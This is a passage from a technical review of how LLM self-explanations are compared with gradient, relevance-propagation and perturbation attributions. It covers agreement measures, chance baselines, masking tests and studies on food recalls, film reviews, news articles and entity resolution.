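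With k = 2, the attribution's top tokens are "drags" and the full stop. One of these two tokens is also in the self-explanation, so the agreement is 0.50. The F1 score is twice the number of shared tokens divided by the combined length of the two lists, which equals this fraction when the lists have the same length.

Krishna and colleagues also define stricter versions that count a token only if it has the same rank or the same sign in both explanations. For a news topic classifier, gradient saliency and gradient × input shared 61% of their top 11 words, but agreement on exact ranks was below 10% for most pairs of methods. These stricter versions don't suit a plain word list, which has no ranks or signs.

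Interviews with practitioners support comparing only the top tokens. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Twenty-four said that scores from different methods aren't directly comparable, and 21 called the set of top features the most critical piece of information. But overlap doesn't depend on how large the scores are, or on any tokens below the cutoff. In the example, "fail" counts as a complete miss, just as "and" would, even though the score for "fail" is three times as high.

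Cutting a map to its top k tokens also requires a rule for ties. If k = 4 and five tokens tie for fourth place with a score of 0.05, only one of them can be kept. Ties are common when a model scores words itself, and Huang and colleagues break them at random, which adds noise to the result.

Other overlap measures give different numbers for the same lists. *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark of explanations for text classifiers, treats exact matching as too harsh and also uses intersection over union. This is the number of tokens in both lists divided by the number in at least one, which is one third here. For explanations that score every token, *ERASER* varies the cut-off and summarises precision and recall across all cut-offs, which avoids choosing k.

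*Cohen's kappa* compares the observed agreement with the agreement one would expect by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

The self-explanation and the attribution's top two agree on six of the eight tokens ("drags" is in both lists and five words are in neither), so $p_o = 0.75$. Each list contains a quarter of the tokens. Two unrelated lists of that length would both include a given token with probability 0.25 × 0.25 and both exclude it with probability 0.75 × 0.75, so $p_e = 0.625$. Kappa is therefore 0.125 / 0.375 = 0.33. Unlike F1, kappa counts tokens that both lists leave out as agreement, but it corrects for the agreement expected by chance. Like F1, it depends on the cut and not on the size of the scores.

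In *Comparing zero-shot self-explanations with human rationales in text classification*, another version of their comparison with human rationales, Brandl and Eberle (2024) chose kappa over F1 because F1 tends to rise with the share of tokens selected and does not correct for chance.

### Choices that change the result

Models often name far more words than people do. When Brandl and Eberle set no limit on the number of words, models returned about 80% of the tokens in short film reviews, where annotators had marked about 30%. In *LLMs as Assessors* (2026), a smaller model asked to highlight the relevant parts of a document highlighted more than half of it in 80.7% of 4,858 cases. A model that highlights the whole document will always include every relevant passage.

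Brandl and Eberle then asked the models for at most as many words as the annotators had marked. This helped, but Mistral-7B still exceeded the limit in about a third of cases, and Mixtral-8x7B named only 14% of the tokens in one set of film reviews, compared with the annotators' 29%. The researchers kept as many of the attribution's top tokens as the annotators had marked, not as many as the model had named. If every text had these average shares, kappa between Mixtral's words and the attribution could not exceed about 0.57, even if every word Mixtral named were among the attribution's top tokens. For one category of news articles about forced labour, where annotators marked 5% of the tokens and Llama 3.1-8B named 23%, the same calculation gives a ceiling of about 0.30. Keeping only as many top tokens as the model named would remove this ceiling.

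The value of k also matters when both lists have the same length. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023), in *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*, note that agreement generally rises as k approaches the length of the sentence. They propose choosing k separately for each map by counting its peaks, which are tokens that score higher than both neighbours and the map's average. On a small classifier of sentence pairs, this gave an average of 4.5 tokens for one method and 7.3 for integrated gradients, compared with the annotators' 4. Compared with a fixed k of 4, it also raised the agreement of integrated gradients and gradient × input with other methods. But the rule can drop words that matter, such as "fail" in one example, which isn't a peak because the full stop next to it scores higher. *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation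 Disagreement* (2024) adds that earlier ways of choosing k for each map don't explicitly account for negative scores.

Agreement scores depend on which tokens are included. In the example, removing the full stop raises Pearson's r from 0.54 to 0.89, and F1 and kappa to 1. Admoni and colleagues exclude punctuation and formatting tokens before comparing maps. This is sensible for finding which meaningful words the two explanations share, but if the model's output depended on the full stop, removing it hides a real disagreement.

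The prompt raises the same issue on a larger scale, because a model asked for words from the review won't name words from the instructions. Suppose the example had 12 instruction tokens in front of the review. If each had an attribution of 0.05, r would rise to 0.63, since both maps would mark 12 more tokens as unimportant. If two of them had 0.40 instead, r would fall to 0.30 and F1 to 0. Brandl and Eberle found that the most relevant tokens were typically in the task instructions, so the second case is realistic. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) computes scores for the whole input but analyses only the scores for the context passage, not those for the question. For extractive self-explanations, the equivalent is to compare only the tokens that the model could have named.

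**Signed or absolute scores.** Suppose the attribution in the example is signed, with "drags" and "fail" positive and the other six tokens negative, all with the same sizes as before. Pearson's r rises from 0.54 to 0.84 because the full stop's score is now negative, which separates it from the named words. Signed scores fit better when the model is prompted for evidence for the label. Absolute scores fit better when it is prompted for what influenced the answer, since a word that pushed the other way could then belong on the list. Top-k measures typically use absolute size, as Krishna and colleagues do.

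Signed scores can also cause errors when researchers normalise a map by dividing each score by the sum. The signed scores in the example add up to −0.10. Dividing by this sum turns "drags" into −3, "fail" into −1.5 and the full stop into 3, and changes r from 0.84 to −0.84. The sign of r reverses because the sum is negative, whereas dividing by a positive sum would leave r unchanged.

Randl and colleagues divide every map by its sum and don't mention taking absolute values first. If their gradient × input maps kept their signs, this division would have reversed the correlation for any text whose map had a negative sum, and the mix of reversed and unreversed correlations could have hidden a real relation. It is unclear whether this happened. Dividing by the sum of the absolute values would prevent it.

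An average r of 0.2 could mean weak agreement on every text, or an r of 0.9 on half of them and −0.5 on the other half. The difference matters to someone deciding whether to trust a single explanation. Randl and colleagues compute r for each text and plot the whole distribution because the values may not be normally distributed. Krishna and colleagues also show distributions. For a neural network trained on criminal-justice records, they found that 10 of 15 pairs of explanation methods had negative rank correlations in multiple cases. Pooling the tokens of all texts into one correlation would be worse than averaging, because long texts would count more and differences between texts would be mixed with differences between words.

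### How much agreement chance produces

Suppose the model had named two of the eight tokens at random. On average it would share half a token with the attribution's top two, for an expected F1 of 0.25. In general, if one list has k tokens, the other has m, and the text has n,

$$\mathbb{E}[F_1] = \frac{2km}{n(k+m)}$$

If the two lists have equal length, the expected F1 for a random list is the share of tokens selected, $k/n$. For example, if both lists cover 30% of a text, the expected F1 is 0.30. If one of them covers 80% instead, it rises to 0.44. An F1 of 0.45 would therefore be well above chance in the first case but barely above it in the second.

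The table gives the worked example alongside some useful reference points. The attribution's list is always its top two tokens.

| Measure | "drags" and "fail" | Best two tokens | Two random tokens (average) | All eight tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.38 | 0.76 |
| Spearman | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0 | undefined |
| Pearson | 0.54 | 0.95 | 0 | undefined |
| F1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
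| Kappa | 0.33 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

These measures have different zero points and ranges. For two methods, Kamp and colleagues' proposed score ranges from 0.5 for lists with nothing in common to 1 for identical lists. The example's score of 0.67 is higher than its F1 of 0.50, but both describe the same single shared token.

A single text can score high by luck even though the average score by chance is zero. Of the 28 ways to pick two of the eight tokens, 13 share at least one token with the attribution's top two, so a random answer would reach an F1 of 0.50 or more 46% of the time. Only three of the 28 pairs (11%) reach an r of 0.54. The example is therefore weak evidence of agreement on either measure, and many texts are needed to show that agreement is better than chance.

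Random words are also an easy baseline to beat. Someone who had never seen the model could pick "drags" and "fail" as the review's negative words and agree with the attribution just as well as the model did. Comparing both explanations with human rationales, for instance through a partial correlation, addresses this problem.

### What a report of agreement should state

A reader needs enough detail to recompute the number. For a single text, it could look like this:

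The words the model named in its explanation exactly matched two of the review's eight tokens, counting punctuation. Pearson's r between whether the model named a token and that token's absolute gradient × input score for the "Negative" logit was 0.54. The comparison excluded the prompt. The highest r possible for any word list was 0.95, and 11% of random pairs of tokens reached at least 0.54.

For a whole dataset, the report should also give the distribution of r, the number of replies that did not match the text, the average number of words named, and how repeated words and split tokens were handled. If an overlap measure is used, the report should include how k was chosen and how ties were broken.

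Even a complete report of agreement does not show whether either explanation is right. *Order in the Court* (2021) argues that without an independent correct explanation, rank correlation shows only whether two rankings are similar. The paper recommends that practitioners stop using agreement to judge how good an explanation method is.

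## The direct comparison on food recalls and film reviews

Randl and colleagues (2024) compared self-explanations with attributions on models whose gradients and attention weights they could read. The words the models named correlated with gradient × input on short food recall notices, but with none of the three attributions on film reviews.

Earlier studies had not made this comparison. Huang and colleagues compared ChatGPT's word scores only with methods that delete words, and Madsen and colleagues tested self-explanations by masking but did not compare them with attributions or human rationales. Randl and colleagues asked whether self-explanations correlate with human judgement and with what happens inside the model.

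### Texts, models and prompts

The researchers had each of three open-weight models from 2024 classify two sets of texts. The models were Gemma 1.1 with 2 billion parameters, Gemma 1.1 with 7 billion, and Llama 3 with 8 billion. All three were instruction-tuned, meaning they had extra training in following requests.

The first set contains the titles of official food recalls. Experts at Agroknow, a food-safety data company, had identified the reason for each recall, and the researchers searched the titles for words that matched it. They drew 200 titles at random and asked the models to assign each one to one of six hazards: biological (77 titles), allergens (53), chemical (29), foreign bodies (20), organoleptic aspects (12, covering faults of taste, smell or appearance) and fraud (9). Each title has only one or two important words, such as "salmonella". The sample may favour titles that name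 the hazard outright, because the experts' reason had to match the wording of the title.

The second set comes from 200 IMDb film reviews, half positive and half negative, in which annotators had marked the passages most informative about the sentiment. To get texts similar in length to the recall titles, the researchers cut a random snippet of one to three sentences from each review, including at least one marked passage. The snippets still averaged 344 characters, compared with 95 for the titles. The evidence is also more spread out, with up to six marked passages in a snippet.

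After a model labelled a text, the researchers asked it for the phrase that most influenced its assessment. If annotators had marked several passages in the text, the researchers asked for that many phrases. They then converted the reply into a map of ones and near-zeros and computed Pearson's r between this map and each of three attributions: GradIn, AGrad and their own IGrad. They also correlated the attributions with the human annotations, which shows whether each attribution agrees more with the model's explanation or with the annotations.

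Correlations on short texts tend to be either high or close to zero. An average recall title has about 24 tokens, at roughly four characters per token. Suppose the model names one of them, and the attribution gives two tokens the same high score and all the others the same low score. Pearson's r is then 0.69 if the named token is one of the two, and −0.06 if it isn't.

The researchers plotted these correlations but reported no averages or significance tests. They described the results in words, such as a clear positive correlation or no clear trend. These results allow a rough comparison of the methods but don't show how strong the agreement was.

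### How well the models did the tasks

The models were far better at judging film reviews than at classifying food hazards. The table gives each model's macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores on each label, so the nine fraud titles together count as much as the 77 biological ones. It also gives the lowest and highest gradient in a text, averaged over all texts.

| Model | Macro-F1, food | Macro-F1, films | Gradients, food | Gradients, films |
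|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 0.30 | 0.89 | −0.03 to 0.03 | −0.02 to 0.02 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.36 | 0.90 | −0.28 to 0.21 | −0.19 to 0.13 |
| Llama 3-8B | 0.34 | 0.95 | −1.05 to 1.04 | −0.64 to 0.58 |

On the food recalls, always answering "biological" would give a macro-F1 of 0.09, and guessing at random among the six labels would give about 0.15. The models did much better than chance but still made many mistakes.

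These mistakes complicate the comparison because an attribution explains the label the model gave, even if it is wrong, while the experts' words explain the correct label. If a model reads "salmonella" and answers "chemical", it may still have relied on "salmonella", and then all the explanations could agree on that word. Or it may have relied on something else in the title. The researchers do not report correlations separately for correct and incorrect answers, so it is unclear whether the explanations agreed less when the model was wrong.

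Better classification clearly wasn't enough to produce agreement. The models labelled most film snippets correctly, but that was the task where their self-explanations and attributions were uncorrelated.

### Correlations with the three attributions

The results for extractive self-explanations were as follows:

| Attribution | Food recalls | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| GradIn | Positive in all three models | No correlation |
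| AGrad | Positive in Llama 3-8B only | No correlation |
| IGrad | No clear trend | No correlation |

The human annotations show the same pattern. On food recalls, they correlated with GradIn in all three models, with AGrad only in Llama 3-8B, and with IGrad in none. On film reviews, they correlated with none of the three methods. Partly for this reason, Randl and colleagues suspect that the agreement on food recalls is indirect.

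Self-explanations were closer to the human annotations than to the attributions. On food recalls, self-explanations had a clear positive correlation with the annotations. On film reviews, for some snippets the model named exactly the passage that the annotators had marked, but for others the two did not overlap at all. Across both tasks, self-explanations correlated more strongly with the human annotations on average than the attributions did. The researchers conclude that self-explanations correlate with human judgement but don't generally correlate with the model's internal dynamics.

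The lack of correlation on film reviews could mean that the models named words that had little to do with their gradients and attention. It could also come partly from the method, which compares a phrase with a map of scores, a difference in format that the researchers mention.

The format can lower the correlation. An average film snippet has about 86 tokens. Suppose the attribution scores decline evenly from the most important token to the least. If the model names 13 tokens, r can't exceed about 0.62, even if those 13 have the highest scores. On a food title where one word has all the attribution weight, a model that names that word can reach an r of 1. So correlations should be lower on films even if the models explained themselves equally well on both tasks. Even with this lower ceiling, though, the film correlations should have been positive if the named phrases tended to contain the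 high-scoring tokens.

Flat gradients are a less likely explanation. The film gradients are smaller than the food gradients in all three models, which the researchers expected because the evidence in a review is spread over more words. They consider the gradients of Gemma-7B and Llama 3-8B large enough to rule out saturation. Gemma-2B has the flattest gradients by far, but they are almost as flat on food recalls, where its GradIn scores did correlate with its self-explanations.

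If the GradIn maps kept their signs, dividing them by their sums may also have reversed some of the correlations. This can't have happened very often on food recalls, because the correlation was still positive in all three models. It may have happened more often on film reviews, where praise and criticism can appear in the same snippet. Positive and negative scores would then partly cancel, and the sum could easily be negative.

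AGrad correlated with self-explanations in Llama 3-8B but in neither Gemma model. Gemma-7B is almost as large as Llama 3-8B, so the difference seems to have more to do with model family than with size. AGrad uses only the last layer, and the two families may distribute information differently over their final positions, but the study doesn't test this.

### What happened when the researchers hid the words

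Randl and colleagues also tested whether the explanations that agreed with each other were more faithful. They masked the tokens in each text in two orders, from highest score to lowest and from lowest to highest. If an explanation is faithful, the label should change early in the first order and late in the second. For the Gemma models, they replaced the masked tokens with the models' own marker for unknown words. Llama 3 has no such trained marker, so they used three hash signs, which people often use to obscure text.

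On food recalls, hiding tokens from highest to lowest score changed the label early for every type of explanation. The researchers take this as proof that the explanations identify the most important tokens. The evidence is stronger for Llama 3-8B than for the Gemma models, because only Llama's label stayed the same when they hid the low-scoring tokens first. If the label changes in both orders, the gaps in the text may be causing the change regardless of which words are missing. The researchers don't describe a test with tokens hidden at random, which would show how often the label changes when any fifth of a short title is missing.

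They did look at what the models answered when the whole text was hidden:

| Model | Food title fully hidden | Film snippet fully hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | "Biological" every time | "Negative" every time |
| Gemma-7B | "Foreign bodies" in 92% of cases | No clear preference for either label |
| Llama 3-8B | Replied that the text was missing in 83% of cases | No clear preference; replied that the review was missing in 19% of cases |

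These default answers limit what the masking test can show. Gemma-2B had originally labelled 30% of the food titles "biological". For those titles, hiding all the text produces the original label again, so the flip rate ends at 70% however faithful the explanation is. Gemma-7B's default was "foreign bodies", which is the correct label for only 10% of the titles, and its flip rate could rise much further. The researchers suggest that the different masking markers may explain why the Gemma models chose a hazard while Llama usually said the text was missing. But Llama did this much less often on film reviews, which were masked with the same hash signs, so the task must matter too.

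The film task has only two labels, and hiding the whole snippet changed the label only half the time, which leaves less room for differences between explanations. With 200 snippets, a flip rate near 50% has a margin of error of about ±7 percentage points, so small gaps between the curves are weak evidence of a real difference.

On food recalls, the most faithful explanations overall were the extractive self-explanations, the human annotations and IGrad. On film reviews, the human annotations did well for Gemma-7B and Llama 3-8B, and extractive self-explanations performed about as well as the attributions. The researchers found no clear connection between how faithful an explanation was and how well it correlated with the words chosen by the model or by people. IGrad correlated with neither, although it was among the most faithful on food recalls, while GradIn correlated with both but was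 not among the most faithful.

Two uncorrelated explanations can both do well on the masking test, possibly because its steps are large. The first step masks a fifth of the tokens, about five in an average food title, so an explanation passes it if the decisive word is anywhere among its top five. Pearson's r also depends on the scores of all the other tokens. IGrad could give "salmonella" a high score, spread the rest of its weight over irrelevant tokens, and have a good masking curve but a low correlation.

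Extractive self-explanations and human annotations did particularly well in the low-to-high order. Randl and colleagues warn that this doesn't necessarily make them more faithful than the attributions, which often give punctuation high scores. When punctuation scores highest, some of the hazard words are hidden before it.

Converting phrases into maps may also help self-explanations here. All the tokens in a named phrase have the same high score, so the phrase usually stays complete until the last step or two. An attribution, however, can give one piece of a word a high score and the next piece a low one. The researchers would then mask the low-scoring piece early, leaving a fragment that the model may not recognise. Masking whole words instead of tokens would remove this difference.

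Overall, the attributions had no advantage over self-explanations on the masking test, so a computed score is not automatically a better guide to the model's behaviour than the words in its self-explanation. But the human annotators knew nothing about Gemma or Llama, and the words they marked were still good predictors of what would change the label. This makes it hard to credit self-explanations with any special insight. Randl and colleagues argue that self-explanations are faithful to the extent that they mimic human assessments.

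### Limits of the study

The researchers describe food classification as an objective task and sentiment classification as a subjective one that can require inferring unstated meaning. They conclude that self-explanations and attributions can correlate when a few specific words determine the label, but that this is not guaranteed for subjective tasks. The results fit this explanation, but two tasks are not enough to show that the difference depends on whether the evidence is concentrated in a few words.

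The tasks differ in many other ways. The food texts are titles, with six labels that vary widely in frequency, while the film texts are running prose with two equally common labels. The models often mislabeled the food texts but rarely the film texts. For the food annotations, experts named the reason for a recall and the researchers searched for it in the title, whereas film annotators marked passages in a review. Each film snippet comes from a longer review, and its label describes the whole review.

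The film data alone would allow a better test. Its snippets contain from one to six marked passages, so one could check whether the correlation with GradIn is higher for snippets with fewer passages. This would vary how spread out the evidence is while keeping the labels, the kind of text and the prompt the same. The researchers don't report this comparison, which would also have to account for length because longer snippets probably contain more marked passages.

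The comparison also covers only three models from two families. These are enough to show that agreement isn't universal, but too few to show how common it is. None has more than 8 billion parameters, so larger models might behave differently.

The researchers also used essentially one prompt, with small adjustments for each task and model. They chose a wording that worked in all their experiments and did not test how other wordings would change the explanations. They argued that this effect depends heavily on the model and is hard to generalise. Asking for a score for every word, or for the words before the label, might have produced different correlations. The study covers only explanations that a model gives after it has answered.

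### The larger study of 2025

In *Mind the Gap*, Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2025) extended the work to models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters and to three classification tasks. They reached much the same conclusion, that self-explanations largely correlate with human judgement but do not fully and accurately follow the model's decision process. A preprint of the paper, with only two tasks, stated this conclusion in the same words, so the third task did not lead the researchers to revise it.

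The 2024 result could be due to model size, since a model with 2 billion parameters may be bad at answering questions about its own answers. But according to the 2025 study, which covers a wider range of models, the gap between plausible and faithful explanations also appears in larger ones.

The researchers call an extractive self-explanation the model's "guess", based on its training data. In 2024 they had described it as the most probable explanation given that data. On this view, a model asked why it labelled a review "negative" writes the kind of phrase that usually follows such a question in its training data. The guess can still be right, especially when a food recall title contains only one word that could indicate a hazard.

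"Guess" is an interpretation, because neither correlations nor masking curves directly show whether the model is guessing. The correlation with attributions on film reviews could also be low because the model has some access to its own processing but reports it in a form that GradIn and AGrad don't capture. The guessing interpretation does explain why self-explanations resemble human annotations more than they resemble the attributions, and why they can pass a masking test, since the words that people would choose often do affect the label.

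The finding has influenced the group's later work. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues, 2026) studied systems that search for documents and then have a language model write an answer from them. To find out which documents the answer depended on, the researchers used Shapley values instead of asking the model, citing the 2025 study for the view that such replies are statistical and not necessarily faithful. Shapley values measure how much each document contributes by comparing the model's output with and without it, in different combinations with the other documents.

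They chose this method because it only changes the input, so it works across language models' increasingly varied architectures. They argue that explanations based on a model's internal state are preferable in principle, because they are tied directly to how the model works. They used integrated gradients for the part of the system that searches for documents, where gradients were easy to compute.

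### Counterfactual self-explanations

In separate chats, Randl and colleagues asked the models to flip their own assessment by changing as few words of the text as possible. They could check each counterfactual by giving the edited text back to the model. On film reviews in the 2024 study, the edits changed the label in 95% of cases for Gemma-7B and 94% for Llama 3-8B, but only 39% for Gemma-2B. On food recalls they worked in only 41%, 29% and 11% respectively. The models could find the important word but often replaced it badly: Llama swapped "salmonella" for "e. coli", which is also a biological hazard, and the Gemma models put "salmonella" in bold. When the researchers treated the edited words as an importance map, they were among the most faithful explanations of film labels for the two larger models, but among the least faithful for the Gemma models on food. In 2025, Randl and colleagues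 dealt with failed edits by generating several varied candidates and checking which ones changed the label. On average this was 16 times faster than SHAP, a method that estimates Shapley values for the words of a text. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, tested ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models on sentence pairs and film reviews, and found that larger models changed their own labels much more reliably (the correlation with size was 0.87). When they asked the models to name the key words before editing the text, the edits overlapped more with human rationales but changed the label less often.

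## Comparisons with occlusion, LIME and relevance propagation

Researchers can't compute gradients for closed models, so they have to change the text and see how the reply changes. Two studies have done this, and a third applied relevance propagation to open models. One of the three did not measure agreement with self-explanations, and the other two did not find agreement comparable to that between self-explanations and gradient × input on food recalls.

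### Attributions computed from the model's replies

*Occlusion* deletes one word at a time. If $f(x)$ is the model's score for a text $x$, and $x_{-w}$ is the same text without the word $w$, the word's attribution is

$$a(w) = f(x) - f(x_{-w})$$

LIME deletes random sets of words, records the model's score for each shortened text, and fits a linear regression whose coefficients estimate each word's effect on the score. SHAP estimates each word's Shapley value, which is the average change in the score when that word is added, across every possible order of adding the words.

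The methods can give different scores when two words carry the same evidence. Suppose a model gives "Negative" a probability of 0.9 for "awful, boring film". The probability stays at 0.9 if either adjective is removed, but drops to 0.5 if both are. Occlusion removes one word at a time, so it gives each adjective a score of 0. Shapley values average over the orders in which the words can be added. Whichever adjective is added first raises the probability by 0.4 and the other adds nothing, so each scores 0.2. LIME also gives each adjective 0.2 if all four versions of the text count equally, but it usually gives more weight to versions close to the original, which lowers the score.

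Occlusion requires the least computation of the three. An 18-word sentence needs 18 extra queries, whereas exact Shapley values require scoring all 262,144 combinations of words, so SHAP has to approximate them.

All three methods work on any model that returns a score for a text. In 2023, ChatGPT did not even give users token probabilities, so this score was unavailable.

### ChatGPT on film reviews

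Huang and colleagues published the first of these comparisons in October 2023, using the 100 film-review sentences and four prompts described earlier. When the prompt called for a list, ChatGPT had to name about one word in five. The researchers asked it to give its confidence as a number between 0 and 1, which they used in place of a probability. They computed occlusion and LIME from changes in that number, using the same prompt as for the word scores. They did not test SHAP.

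Disagreement was high between every pair of explanations, including occlusion and LIME, although both work by deleting words. The disagreement between ChatGPT's word scores and either method is therefore hard to attribute to the self-explanation alone.

The explanations did about equally well on tests of faithfulness:

| Explanation | Drop in score without the top words (higher is better) | Drop in score with only the top words (lower is better) | Flip rate without the top word (higher is better) | Share of words deleted before a flip (lower is better) |
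|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Explanation first* | | | | |
| Occlusion | 0.15 | 0.26 | 18% | 57% |
| LIME | 0.17 | 0.22 | 13% | 50% |
| ChatGPT's scores | 0.19 | 0.25 | 16% | 55% |
| *Label first* | | | | |
| Occlusion | 0.20 | 0.23 | 14% | 64% |
| LIME | 0.27 | 0.20 | 10% | 56% |
| ChatGPT's scores | 0.27 | 0.22 | 7% | 56% |

Occlusion has the highest flip rate for a single word because its top word is, by definition, the one whose deletion lowers the score most. When the researchers deleted the top fifth of the words together, occlusion had the lowest flip rate. With the label first, the rate was 17% for occlusion, 29% for ChatGPT's highest-scoring words, and 31% for both LIME and the words ChatGPT listed. This may be because occlusion can overlook words that matter only in combination, as in the made-up review.

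Huang and colleagues conclude that self-explanations could be a low-cost substitute for LIME. But their tables don't include a baseline of randomly chosen words, so similar scores could mean that all the explanations are good or that all are poor. Many of the gaps also reflect only a few sentences. For example, 29% and 31% differ by two sentences out of 100.

### Why deleting one word showed so little

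ChatGPT's confidence values were too coarse for occlusion to work well. They were mostly round numbers, such as 0.8 or 0.9, and often stayed the same when a word was removed. Occlusion therefore scored 82.6% of words at exactly 0 when the explanation came first, and 54.5% when the label came first. In an 18-word sentence, about three words would have a nonzero score in the first case and eight in the second. The other words are tied at 0, so their ranking is arbitrary.

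In one example, the researchers deleted words one after another from a sentence that praises "one of the greatest" family films ever. Confidence stayed at 0.9 after they deleted "ever", fell to 0.8 after "greatest", stayed there after "family-oriented" and "fantasy-adventure", and fell to 0.5 after "One". By this measure, "One" mattered three times as much as "greatest", but the earlier deletions had already left the text barely a sentence.

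Besides guessing the missing words, ChatGPT may treat the gaps as typing errors, as Huang and colleagues suggest a person would. Deleting the top word flipped between 7% and 18% of ChatGPT's predictions, compared with an average of about 25% that they cite for RoBERTa, a smaller model fine-tuned as a classifier. They see the lower rates as a limit of the usual tests more than a fault in the model, since a person couldn't put a number on the effect of removing one word from a sentence of twenty either.

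It is also unclear what the confidence values mean. The prompt asked how confident ChatGPT was in its chosen label, but the flip test uses 0.5 as the boundary between positive and negative. In the researchers' examples, a review whose story "flattens instead of sharpens" has a value of 0.70, while one about a "hideous, confusing spectacle" has 0.00. ChatGPT may have reported its confidence in the first case and how positive the review was in the second. If so, and if the researchers did not correct for it, the same deletion could raise the value for one negative review and lower it for another.

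The disagreement with occlusion is therefore weak evidence that ChatGPT named the wrong words. LIME should be less affected because it deletes several words at once, but it also disagreed with ChatGPT's scores. Huang and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why methods that disagree so much have similar faithfulness scores. The tests may not be sensitive enough to distinguish good explanations from bad ones, or there may be a much better explanation that none of these methods finds.

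### Relevance propagation on open models

Coarse confidence values are not a problem with open models, because researchers can read each label's logit directly. In *Comparing zero-shot self-explanations with human rationales in multilingual text classification*, Brandl and Eberle (2024) compared self-explanations with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides a label's logit among the input tokens. They used Llama 2-13B, Llama 3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and a compressed version of Mixtral-8x7B.

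The models classified film-review sentences in English, Danish and Italian. They also read English news articles and decided whether each contained evidence of a particular sign of forced labour, such as excessive overtime. Brandl and Eberle asked for an explanation only when the model had answered correctly, so wrong answers could not cause disagreement, as they might have in the food-recall task. The limit on the number of words applied only to the film reviews.

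The table below gives Cohen's kappa, which is 0 at chance level, for the October 2024 version. The ranges cover the four models unless otherwise noted.

| Texts | Self-explanations and annotators | LRP and either of them |
|---|---|---|
| English film reviews (two sets) | 0.53 to 0.60; Mixtral 0.32 to 0.35 | None or slight; above 0.13 for both Llama models on one set |
| News: abuse of vulnerability | 0.06 to 0.16 | Around 0 |
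| News: abusive working and living conditions | 0.15 to 0.27 | Around 0 |
| News: excessive overtime | 0.15 to 0.37 | Around 0 |
| News: physical and sexual violence | 0.24 to 0.44 | Around 0 |

Results on the Danish and Italian reviews were similar. Llama 3.1's agreement with the annotators was 0.54 to 0.59, even though none of the models officially supports Danish. Agreement with LRP was again around 0.

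The LRP lists often differed in length from the model's own, which lowers the highest possible kappa. The observed values are well below even these lowered limits, so unequal lengths can't fully explain the low agreement.

Self-explanations and LRP often favoured the same words. For articles about physical and sexual violence, six of the eight most frequent words in Llama 3.1's self-explanations were also among the eight most frequent in its LRP lists: "violence", "said", "harassment", "abuse", "sexual" and "physical". But these counts pool all the articles, whereas kappa compares tokens at particular positions in one article. If "abuse" appears five times in an article, the model may name one occurrence while LRP scores another highest, so the counts would match even though kappa would show no agreement.

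The researchers also masked the words chosen by annotators, by the model or by LRP and measured how far the probability of the correct answer fell. Overall, LRP had no advantage here either, as the three selections were about equally faithful, with some differences between tasks and models. For excessive overtime, the annotators' words were more faithful than those Mistral chose.

Hiding the words with high LRP scores had a limited effect. Brandl and Eberle looked into why and found the high-scoring instruction tokens mentioned earlier, which came from the question or the label definition. A self-explanation drawn from the article can't include these tokens.

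How much this lowers kappa depends on where LRP's top tokens come from. Suppose a model names five of a review's 18 tokens. All five can match if LRP's top five tokens come only from the review. But if they come from the whole prompt and four of them are in the instruction, only one can match, and kappa for the review can't exceed about 0.27. In the news data, frequent words in the LRP lists include "said", "according" and "2020", which look like words from articles, so at least part of each list seems to come from the article.

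A later version of the study adds newer models, including Gemma 3 and Qwen3, as well as claims about climate change. It leaves the climate claims out of the comparison with attributions and reports kappa only for agreement with human rationales, so the 2024 figures remain the direct comparison between self-explanations and LRP.

### Matching database records

*Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (Teofili, Firmani and colleagues, 2026) tested much newer models on a different task, *entity resolution*, which means deciding whether two database records describe the same thing. For example, a record for a Nikon D850 camera and one for a Nikon D750 may have nearly identical text, but the model numbers show that they are different products.

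The researchers used ChatGPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.1-8B on ten datasets, including products, restaurants and invented books. Each model decided whether two records matched and scored either whole fields or single words. It also edited the records to change its answer. Each prompt contained a plain request, a request to reason step by step, or ten worked examples.

Much of what the study calls agreement is between a model's own explanations:

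| Explanation | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Field scores from one prompt | Field scores from another prompt | Average Kendall's τ of 0.61 to 0.66 for ChatGPT-5, 0.29 to 0.66 for Llama and 0.31 to 0.37 for Claude |
| Field scores | The average of the word scores in each field | Kendall's τ often close to 0 |
| Field scores | The fields the model edited to change its answer | Edited fields held 72–78% of the total score for ChatGPT-5, 6–34% for Llama and 28–43% for Claude |
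| Self-explanations | Explanations computed by changing the records | Separate tests of faithfulness, with no correlation or overlap between the two |

The figures for edited fields need some caution because the study's text describes Claude as more consistent than ChatGPT-5, but its reported values show the opposite. More importantly, none of these results shows whether a model's scores match an attribution. The low agreement between prompts does suggest that no single attribution could closely match all of a model's self-explanations, although changing the prompt may also change what the model relies on.

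The researchers computed attributions with LEMON, a version of LIME for pairs of records, and CERTA, which copies values from other records until the answer changes. They then deleted more and more of the highest-scoring fields or words and measured how accurately the model matched the records. A lower area under the resulting accuracy curve means that accuracy fell sooner. The computed explanations scored below 0.1, while the self-explanations for fields ranged from 0.15 to 0.32.

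Computed explanations beat self-explanations more clearly here than anywhere in the ChatGPT study of 2023. But LEMON and CERTA find important words by altering the records, so a test that deletes words favours them, just as the single-word test favours occlusion. The measure also uses the correct labels, so it tracks how quickly the model loses accuracy rather than how often its answer changes.

Another result suggests that the two kinds of explanation overlap. Computed explanations need many queries, so Teofili and colleagues built a hybrid method, ELLMER. It collects the features that a model scores highly under the three prompts, then runs LEMON or CERTA on the most frequent ones. It starts with half of the fields or five words and adds more if their total score is too low. The CERTA version had almost the same faithfulness as CERTA itself, with an average difference of 0.01. If the self-explanations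 had regularly missed the decisive words, the hybrid should have been less faithful. The result is weaker evidence for fields, since half of them will often include the right one by chance.

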